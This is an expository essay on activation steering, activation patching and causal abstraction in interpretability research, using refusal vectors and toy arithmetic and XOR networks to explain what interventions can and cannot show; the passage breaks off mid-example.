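# Activation steering and causal abstraction as explanations of model behaviour: what they can and cannot establish

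## What steering and causal abstraction do, and the three claims they are used to support

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It computes these probabilities through many intermediate numbers, which make up its internal states. Anyone with a copy of the model can record these numbers, change some of them while the model runs, and see how the output changes. Activation steering and causal abstraction are two research methods that do this. In activation steering, researchers add a fixed vector to one of the model's internal states to push the model toward some behaviour, such as refusing a request. In causal abstraction, they write down a small algorithm that the network might be following, copy parts of the internal states from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the output changes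 as it would if the network followed the algorithm.

Activation steering and causal abstraction both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. They are attractive because they are experimental. A researcher who only observes a model can find correlations between its internal states and its outputs, whereas one who edits a state and sees the output change has found a cause. But if an edit makes a model refuse a request, that does not by itself show why the model refuses requests without the edit. The difficulty throughout the subject is how to infer facts about the ordinary model from facts about the edited one.

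### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a small feedforward network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. An activation, or internal state, is the vector the model computes at one layer and one token position. In GPT-2-XL, an older model used in early steering work, each activation has 1,600 numbers.

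The layers do not replace this vector. They add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out the arithmetic, which comes to this if one leaves aside a rescaling step:

state after a layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

Because the rule applies at every layer, the state at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. This running total is called the residual stream, and every later layer takes its input from it.

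That design makes it easy to intervene by adding a vector to the residual stream, because later layers receive the vector in the same form as any other contribution. The effects are harder to interpret. Every later component reads the altered total, so an edit at one layer can reach the output by many routes, and researchers cannot tell which from the output alone.

### Adding a vector

The steering formula is short:

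h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's original activation, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength, and h′ is the edited activation that the model uses for the rest of its computation. Steering edits nothing else in the model. A larger α steers the model more strongly towards the behaviour, and a negative α steers it away.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) was one of the early demonstrations of activation steering. The researchers ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one activation from the other, scaled the difference and added it while the model completed "I hate you because". Without steering, the model continued with an insult; with steering, it continued with a declaration of love. In another test, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions containing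 wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. Earlier methods had used a separate classifier to perturb activations (2020) or searched for a steering vector by numerical optimisation (2022). Turner and colleagues showed that subtracting activations was enough to produce a steering vector, with as few as two prompts.

Most work on refusal now uses averages over many prompts. The difference of means is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models toward safer answers, builds its refusal vector from harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmful prompts that it answers:

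v = (average over refused prompts) − (average over answered prompts)

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one tracking how dangerous a request sounds and the other tracking whether the model is about to decline. Two dangerous prompts that the model refuses give (4, 3) and (6, 5), averaging (5, 4). Two that it answers give (5, 0) and (5, 2), averaging (5, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (0, 3). Adding αv to the activation for a bread recipe request, (1, 0), gives (1, 3) when α is 1 and (1, 6) when α is 2. If the researcher had instead contrasted the refused prompts with harmless ones averaging (1, 1), the vector would have been (4, 3), and adding it would have raised the bread request's danger number as well as its refusal number. To avoid this, *ALTSTEER* uses harmful prompts on both sides of the contrast.

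A real model has thousands of unlabelled coordinates. Any property that differs on average between the two sets ends up in the vector, whether or not the model uses it. Researchers also have to choose where to intervene. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) computes a candidate refusal vector for every layer and each token position after the user's instruction. The best vectors came from layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 in Qwen 3 8B. Choosing a vector because it steers well is sensible if the aim is control, but it doesn't show that the model itself relies on that vector.

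### Copying a state from another input

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, replaces an activation in one run of a model with one saved from another run of the same model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt (the source input) and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt (the base input) and overwrites the activation at one chosen place with the saved one. If the model now favours "Paris" over "Rome", that place carried information about the landmark.

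The choice of prompts determines which properties the experiment can trace. Both sentences are in English and ask for a location, so the swap doesn't change those properties. If the source were instead an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the swap would trace the prompt's language and leave the landmark unchanged. Deleting the activation is much less selective, because it removes all the information the activation contained.

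Causal abstraction uses the swap to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with the example of a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores their sum somewhere, and then adds the third. If so, copying the stored sum from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should produce 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. One correct output could be a coincidence, so the formal definition requires the hypothesis to hold across all such pairs of inputs.

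The method grew out of a smaller study, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), which applied interchange interventions to BERT, an earlier kind of transformer. At the most promising of the 36 locations it considered, the study found four subsets of its data, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, on which the network behaved like a simple logical procedure. The 2021 paper extended the approach to a harder task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. On this task, a BERT-based model with 88% accuracy partly matched a stated logical algorithm, while a network with 46% accuracy did not.

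### Three claims about one intervention

Researchers use successful interventions to support three different claims. The names below are not standard in the literature, but the distinctions are familiar.

- The control claim: a given edit changes the behaviour under the tested conditions.
- The native-use claim: the model itself uses the edited variable when it produces the behaviour unaided.
- The abstraction claim: the network implements a stated algorithm, with each variable of the algorithm located in its activations.

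The abstraction claim is the strongest of the three because it includes a native-use claim for every variable in the algorithm, plus a claim about how the variables combine.

The control claim is well supported for refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that adding one difference-of-means vector makes chat models refuse harmless instructions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found the same general pattern in three model families, with an effect that was large in Llama, moderate in Qwen and smaller in Gemma.

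A native-use claim can be false even when the control claim is true. Suppose a model has one signal for whether a request is dangerous and another for whether it doesn't know the answer, and its later layers produce a refusal if either signal is high. A researcher builds a steering vector from unanswerable questions and adds it to a request for a bread recipe, and the model declines, so the control claim is true. But the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the model uses this vector to refuse dangerous requests. When somebody asks for a poison recipe, the danger signal is high and the "don't know" signal is zero, so removing the "don't know" signal would not change the refusal. The model may well use the same vector to decline unanswerable questions, so a native-use claim has to specify the behaviour it is about.

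The example is simplified but plausible. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* estimated separate directions for the two kinds of refusal, and in Llama models adding either one produced many more refusals. The stated reasons differed, which counting refusals alone would not have shown. On a matched pair of prompts, the knowledge-specific direction led to more talk of not knowing and the safety-specific direction to more talk of harm.

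*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, yet steering along them gave the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much. If many different vectors work, the success of any one is weak evidence that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues similarly argue about the 2024 result that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) make the more general point in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* that different computations can produce the same answer.

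Even if steering works, the distinction matters for predicting how the model will behave on new inputs. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model refused a request because it detected toxicity or because the prompt mentioned a particular demographic group. A model that refuses because the group is mentioned would probably also refuse harmless questions about that group and fail to refuse toxic requests that mention no one. A steering vector could induce refusals in either model.

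### Why reading activations is not enough

Before interventions became common, researchers mostly studied internal states with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but does not by itself support any of the three claims. A probe does not change the activations, so it cannot establish control, and a model may carry information that no later layer uses. The probe may also rely on something that merely correlates with the property.

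Geiger and colleagues constructed a small network in which probes perfectly recover values that have no effect on the output. Given three numbers, the network computes three internal values: the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. The output layer gives these values weights of 0, 1 and 0, so only the sum of all three affects the output. Because probes can recover the partial sum and the third number, the network appears to add the first two numbers and then add the third. An interchange intervention shows that it does not compute its output this way. On the input (1, 2, 3), the internal values are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. If the partial sum is replaced with 9, its value on the input (4, 5, 6), the output is still 6, whereas the two-step algorithm would give 12.

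Probes are still good for generating hypotheses, and they may be enough for detection. A probe that warns when a model is about to misbehave can be useful even if it doesn't track the cause of the misbehaviour.

### Pearl's three levels, applied to refusal

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from a lower level does not by itself answer a question at a higher one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to interpretability research, with refusal as its running example.

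| Level | Question about refusal | What an answer licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations correlate with refusal? | One can decode refusal from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
| Intervention | Can editing activations induce refusal? | This edit changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the result will hold for new jailbreaks |
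| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have caused refusal? | On this run, that change would have caused refusal | The same holds for other inputs |

Probes belong to the level of association, while steering, interchange interventions and the control claim belong to the level of intervention. The native-use claim goes beyond what either steering or interchange interventions show directly. Joshi and colleagues treat a working steering vector as a control handle, and say that calling it the model's own refusal variable requires further evidence. For instance, the vector should also work on other kinds of prompts and combine properly with the rest of the model's computation.

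Their claim that ordinary activation patching does not reach the counterfactual level is more debatable. They argue that a counterfactual about a particular run needs a model of which hidden factors stay fixed. But Geiger and colleagues observe that a neural network is a closed system under the experimenter's full control. The experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything else held constant, which seems to be enough to answer a question about that raw activation. The objection is stronger when the question is about a concept, such as what the model would have done had it judged the request harmless. Answering that requires knowing which change in the activations amounts to a change in the judgement, and this is what is in dispute.

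Interpretability papers often make stronger claims than their methods support. In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of each claim with the method behind it. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method supported. Typically, the researchers had patched some activations and then wrote that a component "encodes" something or that they had found "the circuit". The figure is rough because language models did the annotation, under human oversight, and agreed with each other only moderately. It also drops to 47% if certain stock phrases are treated as convention. Joshi and colleagues stress that loose wording does not make the underlying experiments unreliable. Readers do need to check what was done in a paper before accepting the claims in its abstract.

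### Sufficient causes and necessary ones

Steering by adding a vector tests only whether a component is sufficient for a behaviour, meaning that activating the component produces the behaviour. It does not test whether the component is necessary, meaning that the behaviour disappears without it. The philosopher David Lewis included both conditions in his 1973 account of causal dependence, under which the effect would occur if the cause did and would not occur if the cause did not.

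Interchange interventions can test whether an activation is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour, depending on the direction of the copy. Heimersheim and Nanda start from a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary to maintain the behaviour. A pair of toy circuits shows why the two tests can give different results.

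Suppose a component C switches on only when A and B are both on. If both are corrupted, restoring just one does nothing, so each looks irrelevant in a sufficiency test, even though breaking either one destroys the behaviour. Now suppose C switches on when A *or* B is on. Restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but breaking only one has no effect because the other still switches C on. The imaginary model with two reasons to refuse is a circuit of this second kind. Its "don't know" signal is sufficient for refusal, but it is not necessary for refusing dangerous requests, on which it is inactive.

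An unused component can pass a sufficiency test. Adding a necessity test helps to establish native use but doesn't settle it, because real networks have backups. When researchers disable certain attention heads (the separate units in a layer's attention part), other heads that normally contribute little take over some of their work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these heads compensated for about 70% of what was lost. A head that does the job on every ordinary input can therefore look much less important than it is, and nearly fail a necessity test.

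The findings also depend on the prompts used. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* calls its direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, based on results from particular models and sets of instructions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tested a wider range of refusals and found that several refusal components remained after it removed a direction.

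## How causal abstraction tests whether a network follows a stated algorithm

The sufficiency and necessity tests above concern one component at a time, whereas an abstraction claim covers a whole algorithm. Researchers therefore first need to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a general definition and makes the strongest case for the approach. Scientists have applied the same mathematics to the weather, epidemics and human brains, where they can measure only some variables and control even fewer. Researchers have full control over a neural network, so a hypothesis about its algorithm makes precise predictions that experiments can refute.

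*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the approach on philosophical grounds. It argues that explaining a behaviour computationally means identifying what makes a difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened had things been different. The answers can differ even for two algorithms with identical outputs. For example, (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) always produce the same total, but setting the stored intermediate value to the same number in both can produce different totals.

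### The algorithm and the network as causal models

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from the values of others. An intervention overrides a rule and fixes the variable at a chosen value. The hypothesis that a network adds three numbers as (a + b) + c becomes a high-level causal model with two rules:

S = a + b

output = S + c

If a researcher fixes S at 9, the output is 9 + c, whatever a and b are. The network is also a causal model. Its activations are the variables, and its weights define the rules.

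An alignment map assigns each variable of the algorithm to its own part of the network and includes a function that translates the activations there into a value of that variable. The map usually leaves out most activations because they correspond to no variable. It can also translate many different activation patterns into the same value, such as S = 9.

The task determines how inputs and outputs are translated. For an intermediate variable such as S, Geiger and colleagues run the network on an input and assign the resulting activations the value that S has when the algorithm runs on the same input. The activations at the chosen site on (4, 5, 6) therefore translate to S = 9. This rule prevents the researcher from reinterpreting the activations after seeing the results. If two inputs produce identical activations at the site but different values of S, the hypothesis fails. Activations that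 no input produces have no translation, so the test relies on interchange interventions, which copy activations from runs on real inputs.

### Exact and approximate abstraction

The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if it makes no difference whether one intervenes on the network and then translates the result, or translates the intervention and then performs it on the algorithm. In symbols, for every intervention i that the alignment map covers:

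τ(Nᵢ) = A_ω(i)

Here Nᵢ is the full state of the network under intervention i, τ translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables, ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm, and A_ω(i) is the state of the algorithm under the translated intervention ω(i).

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to satisfy this definition. Its input is two pairs of shapes, and it answers "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, stores the two answers and compares them. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, so every combination can be tested. Swapping one stored answer gives 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source inputs, and swapping both answers from separate sources gives 81³ = 531,441. The network and the algorithm agreed on all of them.

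Networks that learn from data rarely match an algorithm this well, so the theory also defines approximate abstraction. The researcher chooses a measure of similarity between the two models' states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that condenses the similarities into one number. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the most common version. Its similarity is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise, and its statistic is the average:

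IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(b, s) = A(b, s)]

The sum runs over n pairs of a base input b and a source input s. N(b, s) is the network's output on b after the researcher swaps in the activations from s, and A(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. If 870 of 1,000 swaps give the predicted output, IIA is 87%. Some theorists use the largest disagreement instead of the average, so a single failed swap counts against the algorithm.

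### Which inputs to swap

Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3), so the unedited output is 6. The table gives the output each hypothesis about the site predicts after a swap from each of three sources.

| What the site holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 1, 7) | Source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| b | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| c | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| a + b | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| b + c | 12 | 9 | 12 |
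| a + b + c | 15 | 12 | 13 |

In the earlier example of (a + b) + c, the source (4, 5, 6) gave a prediction of 12. But the hypothesis that the site holds b + c also predicts 12, since 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. A researcher who tested only such pairs could report an IIA of 100% for either hypothesis. The source (4, 1, 7) separates them, because a + b predicts (4 + 1) + 3 = 8 and b + c predicts 1 + (1 + 7) = 9. In general, the two predictions coincide whenever a and c change by the same amount from base to source. The source (4, 1, 7) still cannot distinguish a site that holds b + c from one that holds only a. The source (2, 4, 7) can, because it gives a different prediction for every row.

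Input pairs should therefore be ones for which the rival hypotheses predict different outputs. At a minimum, the swap should change the predicted output, since otherwise a site that has no effect would pass the test. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) uses only pairs that meet this minimum requirement. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fixes the source for every base input in its training, validation and test sets, because the choice of source largely determines what the experiment measures.

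Swapping the whole site cannot show whether it holds a and b separately or holds their sum, whichever pairs the researcher chooses. If it holds them separately, the swap replaces both numbers, and the output is the same as if it held their sum. Holding them separately is still formally consistent with the algorithm, because the alignment map can assign the same value, 9, to both "4 and 5" and "5 and 4". The swap shows that everything the output needs from a and b passes through the site. To find out whether the network has already added them there, the researcher has to look for a smaller part of the site that carries a alone.

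### Finding the variable with distributed alignment search

Early work on causal abstraction matched each variable of an algorithm to its own group of neurons (the individual numbers in an activation). But networks often spread a variable across many neurons that also help represent other things. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its activation has two numbers, which are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. For p false and q true the activation is about (−0.34, 0.94), and for both true it is about (0.60, 1.28). The network answers "true" if the two numbers add up to more than 1.8.

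The first case is the base and the second is the source. If the first neuron held p, copying its value from the source into the base should change the answer to "true". The copy gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". The network instead stores p along the direction (0.94, 0.34). Replacing the base activation's component along that direction with the source's gives (0.60, 1.28), and the answer becomes "true".

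Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training. The steps are as follows.

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm, picks one of its variables, and chooses a site in the network and a number of dimensions k.
2. The researcher draws pairs of base and source inputs and labels each pair with the output that the algorithm gives after the swap.
3. The computer runs the network on both inputs, obtaining the activations h_b and h_s, and replaces h_b with

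   h′ = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

   P is a matrix with k columns, which are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Pᵀ reads off how far the two activations differ along these k directions, and P turns the result back into a change to the activation. Everything perpendicular to the k directions keeps its value from the base input.
4. Training adjusts P, and only P, to make the labelled outputs more probable. The loss is

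   L(P) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y* | b, h′)

   where y* is the label for a pair and p is the probability the network assigns to it after the edit. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. The researcher measures IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

If k equals the full size of the activation, PPᵀ changes nothing and the edit reduces to whole-state patching. With a smaller k, the search can isolate one variable and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. The held-out test in the last step matters because the labels come from the hypothesis, so training optimizes the subspace to make the hypothesis succeed. Later work has found that DAS scores can be inflated even with a held-out test.

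### Steering as one more intervention

The DAS edit adds a vector to the activation, as steering does. With k = 1, P is a single direction u, and the edit becomes h_b + αu with α = uᵀ(h_s − h_b). The pair of inputs determines the strength α in an interchange intervention, whereas in steering the researcher chooses it and usually applies it to every input.

Suppose an activation's coordinate along u is 0 on harmless requests and 3 on dangerous ones. Swapping in the coordinate from a dangerous request always sets it to 3. Steering with a strength of 3 adds 3 to it, so a harmless request moves from 0 to 3, but a dangerous request moves from 3 to 6, a value that no ordinary input produces.

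Causal abstraction can still describe steering. Geiger and colleagues treat steering as another kind of intervention, which ω can translate into a change in the algorithm, such as setting a variable "refuse" to "yes". One can then test whether the network and the algorithm agree under steering. Geiger and colleagues argue that such an analysis may show how to control the network's reasoning, but cannot show how the network reasons unless it also covers interchange interventions. They give the example of an activation with the same value on every input. Copying it from one run to another never has an effect, so it cannot explain why the model treats two inputs differently. Adding a large vector to it may still change the output.

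Steering and interchange interventions differ less sharply when the swap replaces only part of an activation. Both the inserted and the remaining parts come from real inputs, but their combination may be new to the network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that DAS-type swaps can also produce activations outside the network's natural distribution.

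### Published results with DAS

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a small network that had learned the pairwise equality task described above, with random vectors in place of shapes. The algorithm that stores both equality answers reached an IIA of 100%, compared with 60% for the best match from an exhaustive search over groups of neurons. An algorithm that stores only the first object's identity stayed near the chance level of 50%.

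They then tested BERT on judging whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, as with "taxi" and "car". An algorithm with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word entails the second also reached 100%. But a second rotation, trained inside the entailment subspace, split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. BERT was storing the two words there and had not yet computed their relation, just as a site can hold a and b without their sum. The same check on the equality network found no such split, which better supports the claim that it stores an abstract relation. These scores come from the training pairs, so they show that a matching subspace exists, but not whether it works on new pairs.

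Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which was small even for its time. In ordinary DAS, the researcher has to try different values of k, which is slow when an activation has 4,096 numbers. Boundless DAS learns the size of the subspace along with its direction, using a soft boundary that gradually sharpens during training. The task was to say "yes" if a price fell between two limits and "no" otherwise, and Alpaca got 85% of cases right. They compared four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly.

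| What the algorithm stores | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 86% | 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | 60% |
| The pair of limits | 72% | 60% |

The first of the two algorithms that check limits is a less detailed version of the second, so the two are compatible. Each figure is the best result from many layers, token positions and training runs, which biases it upward, but the search was the same for all four algorithms.

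The tests on new inputs are stronger evidence. When Wu and colleagues trained the alignment with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 and tested it with limits of $2.51 and $5.51, IIA was 95%. It was 83% when they changed the answers from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". They also ran the search on a model of the same size with random weights. IIA for that model was at most 69%, about the same as always giving the most frequent answer (66%), and it fell to zero on new inputs.

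Researchers still use DAS. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applied it to how Llama models reason about cyclic concepts. But DAS does not always find what researchers look for. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry digit in four-digit arithmetic problems. The researchers chose pairs of problems for which swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer, and they counted a swap as successful only if the whole answer matched the prediction. On held-out problems, 1.6% of swaps succeeded in one version of the model and 12.5% in the other.

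A failure like this is stronger evidence against the particular alignment than against the algorithm. Wu and colleagues point out that DAS can miss a variable that the network represents in a highly non-linear way. Arbitrary non-linear alignment maps could capture such a variable, but under certain assumptions they can make almost any algorithm fit.

### Scores between chance and 100%

An IIA of 70% means little without a baseline. If the swap should leave the answer unchanged in 60% of pairs, an edit that does nothing will score about 60% when the network is otherwise accurate. The upper limit may also be below 100%, because a network that makes mistakes on the task will not always match an algorithm that makes none. Wu and colleagues therefore colour their charts on a scale from the random-rotation score to Alpaca's accuracy on the task. The algorithms that store the midpoint or the pair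 of limits get a little under halfway up this scale (0.10 and 0.12 out of 0.25). The two that check limits score above the top of it, which is possible because a swap occasionally puts the model in a better state than the one it reaches on its own.

Even with a baseline, an intermediate score has several possible explanations. Suppose a network follows an algorithm exactly on 80% of inputs, and swaps succeed only when base and source are both among those inputs. IIA would then be 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. A network that never follows the algorithm could get the same score if the algorithm's predictions happened to be right for 64% of the pairs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) raise this problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, asking whether an analysis with 70% IIA is mostly right or completely misleading.

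Their main experiment tests the addition example on a real network. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then used DAS to look for each number, each sum of two numbers and the total at every layer. Up to layer 4, they could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the total. In between, single numbers and partial sums had intermediate scores, and the sum of the first two numbers scored higher than the other two partial sums. Pîslar and colleagues attribute this difference to the order of the input, since GPT-2 has access to the first number when it processes the second, but not yet to the third.

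The total scored 100% at every layer, including layers where the model almost certainly had not added anything yet. A large enough subspace contains everything the output depends on, so swapping it produces the source's answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial hypothesis because it makes no claim about intermediate steps. A high IIA is therefore more informative when the hypothesis specifies more of those steps, and we may learn more from a detailed algorithm that scores 85% than from a trivial one that scores 100%.

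They address this by assigning different inputs to different algorithms and the remaining inputs to the trivial one. On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, single algorithms accounted for about half the inputs or fewer at 100% IIA, while two of the combinations accounted for 75% and 88%. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) returns to the approach of the first BERT study and replaces the overall score with a search for groups of inputs on which every swap works. This describes a partial success more informatively, but the search selects inputs because the swaps worked on them, so perfect agreement within a group is not a new test of the algorithm. A new test would require the researcher to identify what those inputs have in common and then predict that the swaps will work on other inputs of the same kind.

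### The scope of a perfect score

Wu and colleagues write that an IIA of 100% would establish a correct causal structure in the model, though perhaps not the only one. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) disputes this for causal abstraction in the general sense, because IIA compares only outputs. For example, an algorithm may have one variable that affects a second, which then determines the answer. Swapping the first variable might produce the right answer in the network by a route that bypasses the site of the second. This would count as a success under IIA even though the network had not followed the algorithm's steps. A researcher can check for this by also comparing the activations at the second site with the value the algorithm predicts there. The same paper observes that most methods let the researcher decide which parts of the network to leave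 out, and do not test whether those parts have no influence.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls a weaker relation "interchange abstraction". This relation has to hold only for states built from the network's responses to real inputs. It is closer to what interchange experiments can establish, and it may be more relevant for explaining ordinary behaviour. But it still requires agreement across all the relevant inputs and interventions, and few experiments test them all. A task whose input is three numbers from 1 to 10 has 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source inputs.

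In practice researchers test a sample, and the score applies to the population they drew it from. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes this explicit by defining fidelity as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. A different distribution can give a different score for the same network, algorithm and alignment map. For instance, the main Alpaca result covers price ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide, because Wu and colleagues excluded narrower and wider ranges, on which the model made errors.

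## What mathematical results show the evidence leaves undetermined

Several conflicting explanations can fit a high score equally well, even if every possible swap has been tested and gives the predicted output. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value fits the available evidence. Joshi and colleagues apply this idea to interpretability. They group hypotheses that no available experiment can tell apart into an equivalence class, and the evidence can at best identify the class. In their example, only one of two iron filings is magnetised. A magnet will reveal the difference, but looking at the filings or weighing them will not. Likewise, what researchers can identify inside a network depends on which experiments they run.

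### Counting the explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when two input bits differ and 0 when they match. The team looked for explanations in the two ways that researchers use on large models.

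One way to explain a network's behaviour is to find a circuit, meaning a part of the network that does the task by itself, and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues deleted everything outside each candidate circuit and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value follows from the gates feeding into it. The circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, or about 536 each on average.

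The other way starts from an algorithm and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values, as in causal abstraction. There are many ways to compute XOR. For example, one algorithm checks that at least one bit is on and that the two bits are not both on, while another checks whether either bit is on without the other. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

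These counts overstate the conflict somewhat. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network can hold the same value in two places, for example in successive layers. Perfect scores for two different algorithms are harder to reconcile. The network might compute both sets of intermediate values, but the two scores do not establish that it does.

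As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

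It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. XOR has only four inputs, so an explanation has little data to fit. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers had only three neurons each, but the result suggests that realistic data alone will not remove the problem.

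A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works, but a causal abstraction claim is about a particular algorithm, so it requires a reason to prefer that algorithm to the others that fit the evidence.

### Unrestricted alignment maps can fit any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues aligned variables only with whole neurons. DAS also allows rotations, and the definition of causal abstraction sets no limit on how complicated the alignment map may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

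1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
3. At every layer, each possible output results from at least one activation.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
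5. The network gives the correct answer on every input.

The fifth assumption limits "any algorithm" to algorithms with the correct outputs, but researchers need interventions to choose between exactly those algorithms. None of the assumptions concerns how the network reaches its answers, so a perfect score under an unrestricted map is no evidence about how it reaches them.

The proof uses a more flexible version of the DAS swap. An invertible function φ translates the base and source activations into new coordinates. The researcher replaces some of the base's coordinates with the source's, translates the result back with φ⁻¹, and lets the network continue. In DAS φ is a rotation, whereas the φ in the proof gives each input a code in which every coordinate is enough to identify the input. A swap then produces a mixture of two codes that belongs to no input, so whoever builds φ is free to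 choose which activation φ⁻¹ assigns to it. They choose one from which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

Suppose a network computes XOR on bits p and q, and its activation at some site has two numbers. The later layers answer 1 if the first number is positive and 0 if it is negative. The four inputs produce these activations:

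- 00 gives (−1, 0)
- 01 gives (1, 0)
- 10 gives (2, 0)
- 11 gives (−2, 0)

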